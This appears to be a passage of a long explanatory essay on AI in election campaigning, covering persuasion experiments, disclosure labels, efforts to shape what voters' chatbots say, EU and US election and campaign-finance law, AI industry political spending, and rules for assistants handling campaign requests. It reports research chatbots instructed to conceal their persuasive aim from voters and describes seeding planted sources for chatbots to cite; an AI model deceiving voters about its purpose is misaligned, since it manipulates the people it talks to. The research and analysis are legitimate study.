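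Others in the business think agents will make an unpopular medium worse. Josh Justice, whose company provides texting by volunteers and competes with the agents, considers it unethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters, though he says a disclaimer would help a lot. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns told NPR that AI is not best used to "rescue channels that people already hate".

### What happens when voters know it is AI

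Labeling a chatbot only as "AI" does little to reduce persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults text with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label. Another saw a card before the chat and a banner during it, both identifying the content as AI-generated. For a third group, the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including its assigned position, its method and an order to hide its aim.

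On a 100-point scale, the chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without an AI label and by 13.1 points with one. The effect fell to 6.3 points when people saw the chatbot's instructions.

The AI label may have failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of each group knew they had talked to a chatbot, and almost 30% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one. A voter who receives two short sentences on her phone has fewer clues about who or what wrote them. But *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found a similar result with written policy messages, where authorship was harder to guess. Researchers told some readers that an expert AI had written a message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Although 92% of those who saw a label believed it, the labels made no significant difference to how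 far the messages changed readers' views.

An AI label shouldn't be relied on to protect voters from persuasion, but it can still be worth having, because a voter may reasonably want to know whether she is talking to a person even if the answer won't change her vote.

Disclosing the chatbot's purpose worked better, though the effect was probably larger than an honest campaign should expect. People who read the instructions learned that the chatbot had been told to conceal its goal, which is itself a reason for suspicion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test a chatbot that simply said its purpose was to change people's minds. They also required everyone to send at least two messages, so they could not measure how many people would have ignored the chatbot after reading the card. The Wisconsin text identified its sender as a virtual assistant and named Taylor, but it invited questions and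 did not openly ask for a vote.

The people who saw the instructions also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. The AI label alone had no such effect. But people do think less of a campaign for using AI when they compare it with one that uses humans. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine hearing from a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. On a seven-point scale, they rated contact from a chatbot more than half a point less acceptable than contact from a human campaigner, and the chatbot lowered their opinion of the organisation by about half a point.

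Yet they were no less willing to take part. In Britain, people who tend to avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot, perhaps because they find it easier to disagree with software than with a person. Andrew Missey, Convos's co-founder, told Campaigns & Elections that some voters reply more readily and talk longer when they know they are texting an AI, though he called the evidence anecdotal.

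Disclaimers on advertisements can hurt candidates more directly. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants tested a mock advertisement for a mayoral candidate, made once with AI and once without. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that approval fell sharply when a disclaimer appeared, and that the disclaimer caused mistrust even when the advertisement contained no AI content. Viewers trusted the advertisement less when the disclaimer was in large type, and many missed it in small type. The consultants have an interest in lighter rules, but their criticism of the wording is fair, because the disclaimer's statement that AI had "manipulated or generated" the advertisement could describe anything from a synthetic voice-over to a faked confession. New York University researchers also tested labels on advertisements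 for invented candidates in 2024, and Marketplace covered the research that year under the headline *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows*.

Candidates have a reason to keep quiet about using AI, but doing so is risky. In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people on public health messages, readers who knew from the start that AI had written a message found it less credible and remembered 17% less of it. Those who found out afterwards trusted the source much less. A health agency has to live with that loss of trust for years, but a candidate two weeks from polling day may gamble that nobody will find out in time.

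### Campaigning to the voter's own chatbot

Campaigns can also try to influence what ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini tells voters who ask about the election. About 25% of eligible American voters have asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote, according to Cameron Hickey of the National Conference on Citizenship, quoted in *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post. Only a tiny share of Claude conversations concern elections, which is consistent with Hickey's figure because a voter may ask one question about a candidate and hundreds about other things.

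Some of this work fills real gaps in chatbots' information. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for the board of a Denver-area transit district who learned that chatbots seemed to have trouble with questions about his race. Run for Something, a group that helps progressive candidates, had discovered this using CampSight, its tool for tracking chatbots' answers. The candidate arranged profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election reference site, so that it would list the contest. This gave voters and his rivals' campaigns accurate information.

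The Texas firm Visigent proposed a strategy that went much further to Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. It involved hundreds of policy pages written for chatbots to find, paid placements on websites the models already cite, and material on YouTube and Reddit. The firm would track the chatbots' answers and keep changing the content until the answers reflected Minogue's platform. His campaign did not respond to Reuters, and the proposal alone does not show that he accepted it. Thomas Howell, Visigent's chief executive, argued that if candidates don't publish the right information, nobody knows what the chatbots will pick up.

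Howell's argument justifies publishing a clear account of a candidate's policies under the candidate's name, but not disguising where the account came from. If the island candidate posts her ferry plan on her website, a chatbot can report it as her plan, and a voter can treat it as a politician's promise. If her staff praise the plan on Reddit while posing as ordinary islanders, they are astroturfing, even if they expect only software to read the posts. A paid article that looks like independent journalism is deceptive for the same reason. Reuters's description of the Visigent proposal doesn't make clear whether readers would have known who paid for the placements or wrote the Reddit material.

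Hundreds of signed pages are harder to judge, because each may be accurate but together they could crowd out reporting by people with no stake in the race. The voter is also less likely to be on her guard, because she asked an assistant she may regard as neutral. Chatbots can help by naming their sources, so she can see when an answer rests on the candidate's own website. But if a source was planted, citing it would make the claim look more independent than it is.

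## What does election law already forbid or require?

Few election laws stop a campaign from using AI to write its messages. Election laws instead regulate specific practices, such as using personal data to choose an audience, fabricating a voice, or placing recorded calls to mobile phones. The European Union has gone furthest in regulating targeting, while American states have concentrated on fabricated recordings.

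### Targeting and voter data in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Its definition of political advertising covers preparing or spreading a message for a party, candidate or campaign group, by any means, unless the message is purely private or commercial. It also covers messages from anyone else that are "liable and designed" to influence a vote or a law. Usually someone has paid for the message or an organisation has produced it in-house. The definition excludes ordinary journalism and opinions that people express in a personal capacity.

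The strictest rules concern online advertisements. A campaign may use personal data to choose who sees one only if it meets three conditions:

- it collected the data from the person herself;
- she explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent;
- it does not profile her using sensitive data, such as her ethnic origin, religion, health or political opinions.

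The ban on sensitive profiling applies even with consent, and it also covers guesses. A campaign that infers a woman's religion from the pages she visits is using sensitive data, even if it guesses wrong. The consent rule also applies to information that was already public. A campaign that uploaded an electoral register to a social network to pick an audience would fail the first condition, because the voters had not given the campaign the data.

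Parties can still email newsletters to members and subscribers using the details those people supplied. A party loses this exemption if it uses personal data to choose who receives which message, for example by sending an article on pensions only to older subscribers.

Companies that publish political advertisements must label them as political, name the sponsor and say whether the advertisement was targeted. An accompanying notice must state how much the advertisement cost and where the money came from. For targeted online advertisements, voters must also be able to find out which groups the campaign aimed at and whether it used AI to target or deliver the message. The regulation does not require anyone to disclose that AI wrote the advertisement.

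The regulation also requires a public repository that keeps online advertisements for seven years. Rivals and reporters could use it to check whether a candidate was promising different things to different groups, much as Titova proposed. However, the labelling and repository rules apply to advertising services, so only the targeting rules cover work a campaign does in-house.

If the invented island were in the EU, its candidate could therefore post her 3,000 letters without meeting either set of requirements. The letters are not online, and the printer and the post office are too marginal to count as advertising services. The EU's general data-protection law would still apply to the names, addresses and other details she used. If she emailed the letters, the consent rule would probably apply too, because the newsletter exemption would be unnecessary if the rule did not cover email.

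The regulation's targeting rules also would not stop her from sending the burglary text to everyone on the island on the evening of the redundancy notices, as long as she didn't use personal data to select recipients. The preamble warns about advertisements that reach people when they are vulnerable, but the binding rules restrict the use of personal data.

Google and Meta decided to stop carrying political advertisements in the EU in response to the regulation, according to the encyclopedia article *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Their decision deprives honest campaigns of a cheap way to reach voters, but does less to stop advertisers who hide what they are doing. Anonymous advertisements still reached large audiences before Cyprus's 2026 election.

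### Software meant to influence votes

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, classifies as high-risk any AI intended to influence an election or the way people vote. Companies may still offer such systems, but they must manage the risks, document how the systems work and allow for human oversight. This category leaves out software whose output people do not encounter directly, for example a program that handles a campaign's logistics, according to the text quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

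The European Commission has published examples of how it would apply this distinction.

| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that tries to persuade voters to support a candidate | Yes |
| Tool that optimises who sees a political advertisement | Yes |
| Quiz that recommends a party based on a voter's views | Yes |
| Tool that drafts messages for a party to review and deliver | No |
| Tool that schedules rallies or manages volunteers | No |
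| Tool that predicts which past donors will give again | No |
| Election authority's neutral chatbot about where and when to vote | No |

Like OpenAI, the Commission treats a campaign chatbot more strictly than help with a speech. The Commission does not consider a drafting tool high-risk if the party reviews and delivers the text, but OpenAI prohibits messages tailored to groups of voters even if a person reviews them.

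Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which makes general-purpose assistants hard to classify. OpenAI can cite its ban on campaign chatbots as evidence that it does not intend ChatGPT to influence votes. A campaign that builds a persuasion chatbot on a general model sets that purpose itself, and may take on a provider's legal duties. European Partnership for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk AI systems* (2026) argues that hardly any applications will fall into the election category. The Commission's examples suggest that purpose-built chatbots and targeting tools will fall into it, so the larger gap in coverage is probably general assistants that campaigns use without telling anyone.

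These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act's separate ban on manipulative AI has applied since February 2025, but its threshold is high. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must be intended to distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must then make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or someone else. A related ban on AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation has the same harm requirement.

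It is unclear whether being tricked into voting a certain way counts as this kind of harm. The Act's preamble emphasises serious damage to people's health or finances. A chatbot that frightened a pensioner into giving her savings to a campaign would fit that description much better than one that frightened her into voting for the campaign's candidate. The ban is therefore narrower than any of the philosophical accounts of manipulation, none of which requires the victim to lose money or fall ill.

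### American laws on fabricated recordings

In August 2026, 29 American states had laws in effect on AI-generated election content, and courts had permanently blocked such laws in two others, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counts 31 states because it includes the two with blocked laws, California and Hawaii. A September ruling limited the use of Montana's law without striking it down.

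Most of these states require a label, but a few ban deceptive fakes even when they are labeled. Axios lists Maryland, Minnesota and Texas as states with bans, and MultiState adds Oregon. Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) describes another approach, which gives people a property-like right to their own face and voice. In Virginia, for example, a candidate can sue someone who imitates her with AI.

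Many of the laws apply only near an election, most often in the last 90 days. Texas's ban covers the last 30 days. In June 2026, the group Citizens for Sanity announced an advertisement in which an AI-generated James Talarico wore a dress and sang about gender transitions for minors (FiftyPlusOne, 2026). The Texas ban could not apply to the advertisement until October.

Election deepfake laws mostly cover realistic images, video or audio of people doing or saying things they did not. They generally do not require a label on a leaflet written by ChatGPT. Many apply only to material intended to hurt a candidate, as FiftyPlusOne notes, so they may not cover a fabricated video that makes a candidate look heroic.

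### Why courts have struck some of them down

The US Constitution protects much false speech, especially about politics. A government that restricts political speech because of its content must usually show that it has a compelling reason and that no less restrictive measure would work.

California's AB 2839 failed that test in August 2025. The law let anyone who received a deceptive fake sue over it if the fake was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances. The challengers included Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, and the satirical site The Babylon Bee. In its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that fakes can threaten elections. But it found that the law penalised fakes that damaged a candidate but not flattering ones, and that California had not shown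 that fact-checking, public education or existing laws such as defamation would be inadequate.

The judge suggested that a narrower law might survive if it covered false statements about when, where or how to vote, or speech that actually interfered with voters. Officials can check a polling date against a public record, but they would have much more trouble deciding whether an attack on a candidate's record was misleading, and they might be tempted to judge their opponents more harshly.

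In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck down the state's law on election deepfakes in *Babylon Bee, LLC v. Lopez* (2026). The law prohibited distributing unlabelled fakes in reckless disregard of the "risk" of harming a candidate or changing voters' behaviour. The judge thought this too vague, because speakers would have to guess which jokes officials might consider risky. Speakers could comply by adding a disclaimer, which in a video had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), the state's expert agreed that better media literacy would help people spot fakes, but said teaching it would cost more than a ban. The judge held that saving money could not justify restricting speech.

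Both courts relied on free speech, but a second California law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to block deceptive election content, failed for a different reason. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) found that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

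The Montana ruling is more limited. It prevented officials from enforcing the state's law against one political action committee and Dan Bartel, a former legislator who coordinates its advertising (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). The law still applies to everyone else. District court rulings do not bind courts in other states, so other states' laws may or may not survive a challenge.

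### False identities and undisclosed bots

Federal law has no special rule for AI in campaign advertisements. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign-finance law, decided in September 2024 not to write one. The FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whether or not the misrepresentation involves AI.

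That ban has two parts. Candidates and their agents may not damage a rival by pretending to speak or act for him, and nobody may raise money by pretending to represent a candidate or party. A fake letter announcing a rival's withdrawal would fall under the first part if another candidate's staff sent it. An openly sponsored attack video with a fabricated speech is a harder case, because its makers imitate the rival without necessarily claiming to act for him. The island candidate's invented supporters would probably fall outside both parts in an American federal race, since they are neither candidates nor fundraisers.

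Laws on bots come closer to regulating conversation. California prohibits people from using a bot online to influence a vote if they intend to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the message. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable under this law. A campaign that hides its bot but makes only accurate claims may not break the law either, and it is unclear whether ordinary text messages count as online. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This rule applies regardless of what the campaign intends or whether its claims are true.

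### Automated calls and texts

Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice told them to stay home. Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) links these calls to a ruling by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) a few weeks later. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million because the calls displayed a false caller number. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him in 2025 of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

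The FCC (2024) clarified that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law that restricts calls using an artificial or recorded voice. Callers therefore need the recipient's consent unless an exemption applies. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) explains that a campaign cannot avoid the rule by having a person control the voice during the call. People who have agreed to receive such calls may still get them, and political callers can make a limited number of artificial-voice calls to landlines without consent, so the FCC's press release was too broad when it announced that the agency had made AI voices in robocalls "illegal".

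Text messages face looser rules than calls with AI-generated voices. The FCC counts texts as calls, according to Wilson Sonsini's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Are Artificial Under the TCPA*, but its ruling on AI voices doesn't cover written messages. Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA* (2024) points out that the ruling does not require consent merely because AI wrote a text. The TCPA also restricts automatic dialling systems, but in 2021 the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment using a random or sequential number generator, which usually excludes systems that text people from a voter file. These rules could change, because a 2025 Supreme Court decision means trial courts no longer have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the TCPA.

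A campaign therefore usually needs consent to have an AI call voters' mobile phones, but often does not need it to have an AI argue with the same voters by text. The Act exists mainly to prevent nuisance and invasions of privacy, so its rules do not depend on how persuasive a conversation is. The experiments that found AI more persuasive than skilled humans used text, which the Act restricts less than calls.

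### Malta and Iceland

The EU regulation on political advertising applies in Malta. In the three months before an election, advertising companies may serve only sponsors who declare that they are EU citizens, foreign residents with a vote, or EU-based organisations that nobody outside the EU controls. If a government calls an election at shorter notice, this restriction starts with the announcement. In Malta's 2026 campaign it therefore lasted barely a month, and most of the web domains in the suspected influence operation already existed when it began.

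The labelling rules also do not apply to unpaid posts, which excludes much of what fake accounts do. They do cover paid advertisements, but advertising companies rely largely on what sponsors declare and need not conduct expensive investigations. A sponsor can therefore complete the declaration with a false name and not reveal who is paying.

Iceland is outside the EU, but through the European Economic Area it follows much of the EU's market law, including the general data-protection rules. Those rules limit how a campaign can use voters' personal details, but they don't fill the gap in oversight that ODIHR described, because they don't make anyone responsible for monitoring coordinated fake accounts.

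### What is lawful almost everywhere

In most democracies, a campaign can legally ask for votes under its own name using accurate arguments, including ones written by software. It may have to label its advertisements, get consent to use personal data, respect spending limits or stop campaigning just before polling day. These duties seldom depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

The island candidate's speech, canvassing script and five leaflets would therefore normally be lawful. Her 3,000 letters would be too, if she had the right to use the voters' details. The misleading leaflet about her rival's ferry vote would probably also be lawful, since every statement in it is true.

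Whether the candidate can lawfully send a message to keep her rival's voters at home depends on what it contains. Hawaii already prohibited knowingly false information about the time, date, place or means of voting before it passed its law on fakes, and US federal law forbids intimidating voters. An accurate account of the rival's broken promises would normally be lawful, even if she hoped it would discourage his supporters from voting. OpenAI's rules prohibit that message and the 3,000 letters, so they restrict her use of its assistant considerably more than election law usually restricts her campaign.

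## Does cheap AI persuasion undo limits on campaign money?

Many countries limit how much money a campaign may raise or spend. Britain has capped candidates' spending since 1883, and Canada caps donations and spending. If AI makes votes much cheaper to win, a campaign could stay under its cap and still persuade far more people than lawmakers expected.

### Why countries limit campaign money

A candidate who owes her campaign to one rich donor may feel she has to repay him with a contract or a vote. Donation limits reduce that risk by keeping each gift small. Spending caps help indirectly, because candidates who need less money have fewer favours to return. Caps also keep rivals roughly equal and are meant to give every side a fair hearing, which is difficult if one campaign has bought most of the advertising. Canada's Supreme Court relied on this kind of fairness when it upheld spending limits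 on outside groups in 2004.

The US Supreme Court accepts only preventing corruption as a reason to limit campaign money. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), it upheld limits on donations because a large gift might buy a favour, but struck down limits on spending because a campaign that pays to spread its views is exercising free speech. An individual may therefore give a federal candidate no more than $3,500 per election in the 2025–26 cycle, while the candidate may spend as much as she can raise.

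In *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the limit on what parties spend in coordination with their own candidates, one of the few spending limits that remained. The majority held that the government may restrict campaign money only to prevent the exchange of money for official favours, or the appearance of it. They thought donation limits, disclosure and the rules against passing a donation to a candidate through a party did enough to prevent that.

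A spending cap limits persuasion only if the price of winning a vote stays fairly stable. If that price halves, a campaign can win twice as many votes under the same cap. The American case against caps also depends on the price of reaching people. The Supreme Court has quoted its 1976 view that "virtually every means of communicating ideas" costs money, so a spending limit shrinks the audience a speaker can reach. If messages cost almost nothing, a cap would restrict less speech, but it would also do less to keep rivals equal.

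### What a persuaded voter costs

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of persuading one voter with a chatbot and with video advertising. A voter has to receive a message before it can persuade her, so they divided the cost of getting one person to receive the message by the share of recipients it persuades.

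In the surveys, chatbots and videos were about equally persuasive among people who had agreed to take part. Each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about five points a month later. The cost estimates use the five-point figure.

People outside a survey pay less attention to advertisements, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain in an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, 1%, which left an effect of 0.05 points, or one voter in every 2,000. Campaign professionals put the price of 1,000 showings at $50 in 2024, so each persuaded voter would cost $100.

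For chatbots, they paid to find people willing to talk.

| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for taking part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a site that pays people to join studies | $2.39 | $48 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a range of $48 to $75 from work published in the Journal of Experimental Political Science in 2026.

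Running the AI cost about five cents per conversation, so a free model would lower these prices by at most 2%. A more persuasive model could lower them further. Newer chatbots were about one and a half times as effective as an advertisement in Chen and colleagues' later survey. If that advantage lasted a month, the lowest estimate would fall from $48 to about $32.

A campaign may struggle to win many votes at these prices. Prolific had about 110,000 American users, and a chatbot that talked to all of them would win about 5,500 votes. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement that offered payment, and only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million adults would win about 57,000 votes. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes, slightly more per person reached.

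The comparison also heavily favours chatbots, because Chen and colleagues cut the effect of advertisements by 99% but did not cut the effect of chatbots. They acknowledge that this may overstate what chatbots can do. With the median expert's figure of 14%, a vote won by advertising would cost about $7. Even with the 99% cut, it would cost $5 to $16 at Google's quoted prices of $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 showings. The estimates therefore do not establish that chatbots are cheaper than advertising. Chen and colleagues also count a changed mind about a policy as a vote, though voters are usually harder to persuade on a choice between candidates.

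### One cap, two prices

Suppose a mainland constituency has 80,000 voters and a spending cap of $60,000. The incumbent spends the full amount and his challenger can raise only $20,000. The table shows how many voters each persuades at $100 per voter, and then at $50.

| Price of a persuaded voter | Incumbent | Challenger | Incumbent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 for both | 600 | 200 | 400 |
| $50 for both | 1,200 | 400 | 800 |
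| $50 for the incumbent, $100 for the challenger | 1,200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| $100 for the incumbent, $50 for the challenger | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| $50 for each side's first 80 voters, then $100 | 640 | 240 | 400 |

When the price of persuading a voter halves for both candidates, the incumbent still spends three times as much as the challenger, but his lead doubles from 400 voters to 800. Parliament would have to halve the spending cap to $30,000 to keep him at the 600 voters he could persuade before. His lead would then be only 200, because the challenger's $20,000 would still be within the cap.

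The last row is probably the most realistic. If one conversation in 20 changes a mind, the incumbent needs to talk to 24,000 people, or 30% of the electorate, to persuade 1,200. If 2% talk to each candidate's chatbot, in line with the reply rates of 2026, each candidate can hold 1,600 conversations and win 80 votes at the low price before having to go back to advertising. Each gains 40 votes from the cheaper method, a 20% improvement for the challenger and 7% for the incumbent. A cap would become much less effective if voters were more willing to talk to campaign chatbots.

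### When free AI counts as a donation

Campaign-finance law also covers gifts of goods and services, known as in-kind contributions. According to the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, a company makes a contribution if it supplies a service to a campaign free or for less than the "usual and normal charge". FindLaw's *Gift, subscription, loan, advance or deposit of money* defines that charge for services as a commercially reasonable rate at the time.

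A candidate who uses the free version of a chatbot is probably not receiving a contribution, because it is free to everyone. If the company gave her a paid service for free because it liked her policies, that would be a contribution, which federal law bars corporations from making to candidates. But in 2018 the FEC let Microsoft give campaigns extra account security at no charge, because the company had commercial reasons for the offer and would make it regardless of party. An AI company could perhaps defend a discount for all campaigns in the same way.

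The law values a gift at its market price, regardless of how many votes it might win. At five cents a conversation, a supporter could pay the AI costs of 70,000 conversations without exceeding the $3,500 donation limit. Canvassers would need almost 12,000 hours to hold that many ten-minute conversations. The campaign would still have to find 70,000 people willing to talk, and anything it paid to reach them would count as spending.

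### Volunteers with an assistant

American campaign finance law largely exempts volunteers. The FEC advises that unpaid people may campaign online "without restriction", even with a candidate's knowledge, and that their work is neither a contribution nor an expenditure. The exemption also covers their use of equipment and services such as computers, according to the FEC's *Volunteer activity for nonconnected PACs*. A supporter who uses her own AI subscription to write 5,000 posts for a candidate would therefore probably not have to report any of them.

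FindLaw's *Uncompensated Internet activity by individuals* lists payments that still count as contributions despite the exemption, including more than a nominal fee for placing a public message and the cost of buying an email list at a political committee's direction. The contribution rules therefore apply if the supporter pays more than a nominal fee to promote her posts.

Exempting volunteers' time from donation limits made sense when a volunteer's output depended on her free time. Someone who could write ten letters in an evening was no threat to those limits, but with an AI assistant she can write thousands. British law has a similar gap, because it counts free professional services towards a candidate's spending cap at their market value but doesn't count volunteers' time. A regulator could count large automated mailings as spending, regardless of who sends them. It would then have to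 set the threshold high enough to spare people who email their friends from accounting requirements.

### Help from abroad

US law bars foreign nationals, except permanent residents, from giving candidates money or anything else of value, and from spending money to elect them. Even small sums are illegal. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court rejected a challenge to the ban from a Canadian lawyer in New York who wanted to print flyers supporting Barack Obama and hand them out in Central Park. But the FEC has let foreign nationals volunteer their own time, as long as they take no part in a campaign's decisions.

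A foreign student who drafts leaflets for an American candidate on a free chatbot is probably a volunteer. If he also pays $2,500 for the computing needed to run 50,000 chatbot conversations with voters, he is probably making an illegal contribution. Using a monthly subscription he already has is harder to classify, because it is unclear whether the exemption for volunteers' equipment covers foreigners. He would also break the law if he chose which voters the chatbot contacted, because foreigners may not make campaign decisions.

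Where the model was made matters much less. A campaign may buy services from a foreign company at the normal price, and an open-weight model that anyone can download free is unlikely to count as a gift to one candidate. But bans on foreign money are easier to enforce when there is a payment to trace, and someone abroad who runs such a model on his own computer may leave no invoice or bank transfer connecting him to the campaign.

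### Who gains from cheaper persuasion

AI most plausibly helps poor challengers with work they could not otherwise afford. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* argues that cheap chatbots can provide personal contact with voters that once required large budgets and staff. The island candidate gets a competent speech and leaflet for the price of a subscription, while her richer rival gains less because that campaign already employed a writer.

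A challenger's advantage from cheap AI is less clear once she has to reach voters. In Chen and colleagues' estimates, nearly all the cost was for getting people to talk, so a candidate who already has a good contact list saves far more than one who gets a cheaper model. An incumbent may have built up that list over several elections, and a cap on this year's spending doesn't affect it. He may also have better records of which voters are undecided.

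The choice of model matters too. In Chen and colleagues' survey, Claude Sonnet 4 moved opinion on the minimum wage by 15.9 points, about a third more than GPT-4.1's 11.7. Both models are old now, but a gap of that size would be worth paying for. AI companies also have some influence over how equal the contest is, because they can restrict campaigns' access to the better model.

### AI companies as political donors

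AI companies and their backers were also large donors in the 2026 American elections. Much of their money went to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they act independently of candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, puts the industry's donations at over $180 million in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That total is higher partly because it includes gifts to nonprofits and money that super PACs had not spent.

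Leading the Future, one of the two dominant networks, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million by April.

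Public First wants stronger safeguards. In February, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a nonprofit related to Public First, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Sledge reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that the company barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. The nonprofit does not disclose its donors, though Anthropic disclosed its gift, according to a news story reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

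The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law who was seeking a Democratic nomination for the House. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, the most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

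The cryptocurrency industry spent even more, about $170 million. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake, the industry's main super PAC network, backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won. These results don't measure how many votes the money changed, but they are a reason to distrust any estimated price per vote. Political money can also work without changing votes, if politicians avoid offending an industry for fear that it will fund their opponents' advertisements.

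OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have a stake in who wins, directly or through their leaders, and they also decide what campaigns may do with their assistants. A candidate who supports state AI laws might write her speeches with ChatGPT while a group that Brockman funds advertises against her. Neither company's published rules distinguish between candidates by their politics, and Brockman's donations are his own. But applying the rules on scale and targeting takes judgement, and outsiders cannot see whether a company enforces them equally. Campaign-finance law would be a weak check because regulators, who can put a dollar value on a discount for a favoured candidate, would struggle to do the same for the suspension of her rival's account.

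A company could also bypass campaigns and have its assistant argue for the policies it wants. Velez and colleagues chose basic income for their experiment partly because AI developers have an interest in it, and a nonprofit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has studied it. Their covert chatbot barely changed people's opinions, so unequal treatment of campaigns may be the more practical danger. Companies could reduce that danger by publishing how many campaign accounts they suspend from each party, holding groups their executives fund to the same rules as other groups, and deciding appeals before polling day.

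## How should an assistant answer a campaign's request?

OpenAI and Anthropic give campaigns different answers to the same requests, and neither the experiments nor election law can show which company is right. An experiment can estimate how many votes a letter will change, but whether an assistant should write the letter also depends on what candidates owe voters and what AI companies owe candidates, which are matters of judgement. Four rules cover most of the positions that companies and their critics have taken.

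### Four candidate rules

Under a **deception rule**, the assistant refuses to mislead voters about anything that matters, hide who is behind a message, pass off software as a person, or help with demobilisation. It helps with everything else, in any quantity and for any audience. Anthropic's current policy comes close to this, though it covers demobilisation only by deception or intimidation. The best argument for the rule is that the acts it forbids wrong voters even if they change no votes, so an assistant can apply it without waiting for better experiments. The request also often contains the evidence needed to apply the rule. For example, an assistant can refuse to sign a letter with an invented name without knowing how many copies the campaign will print.

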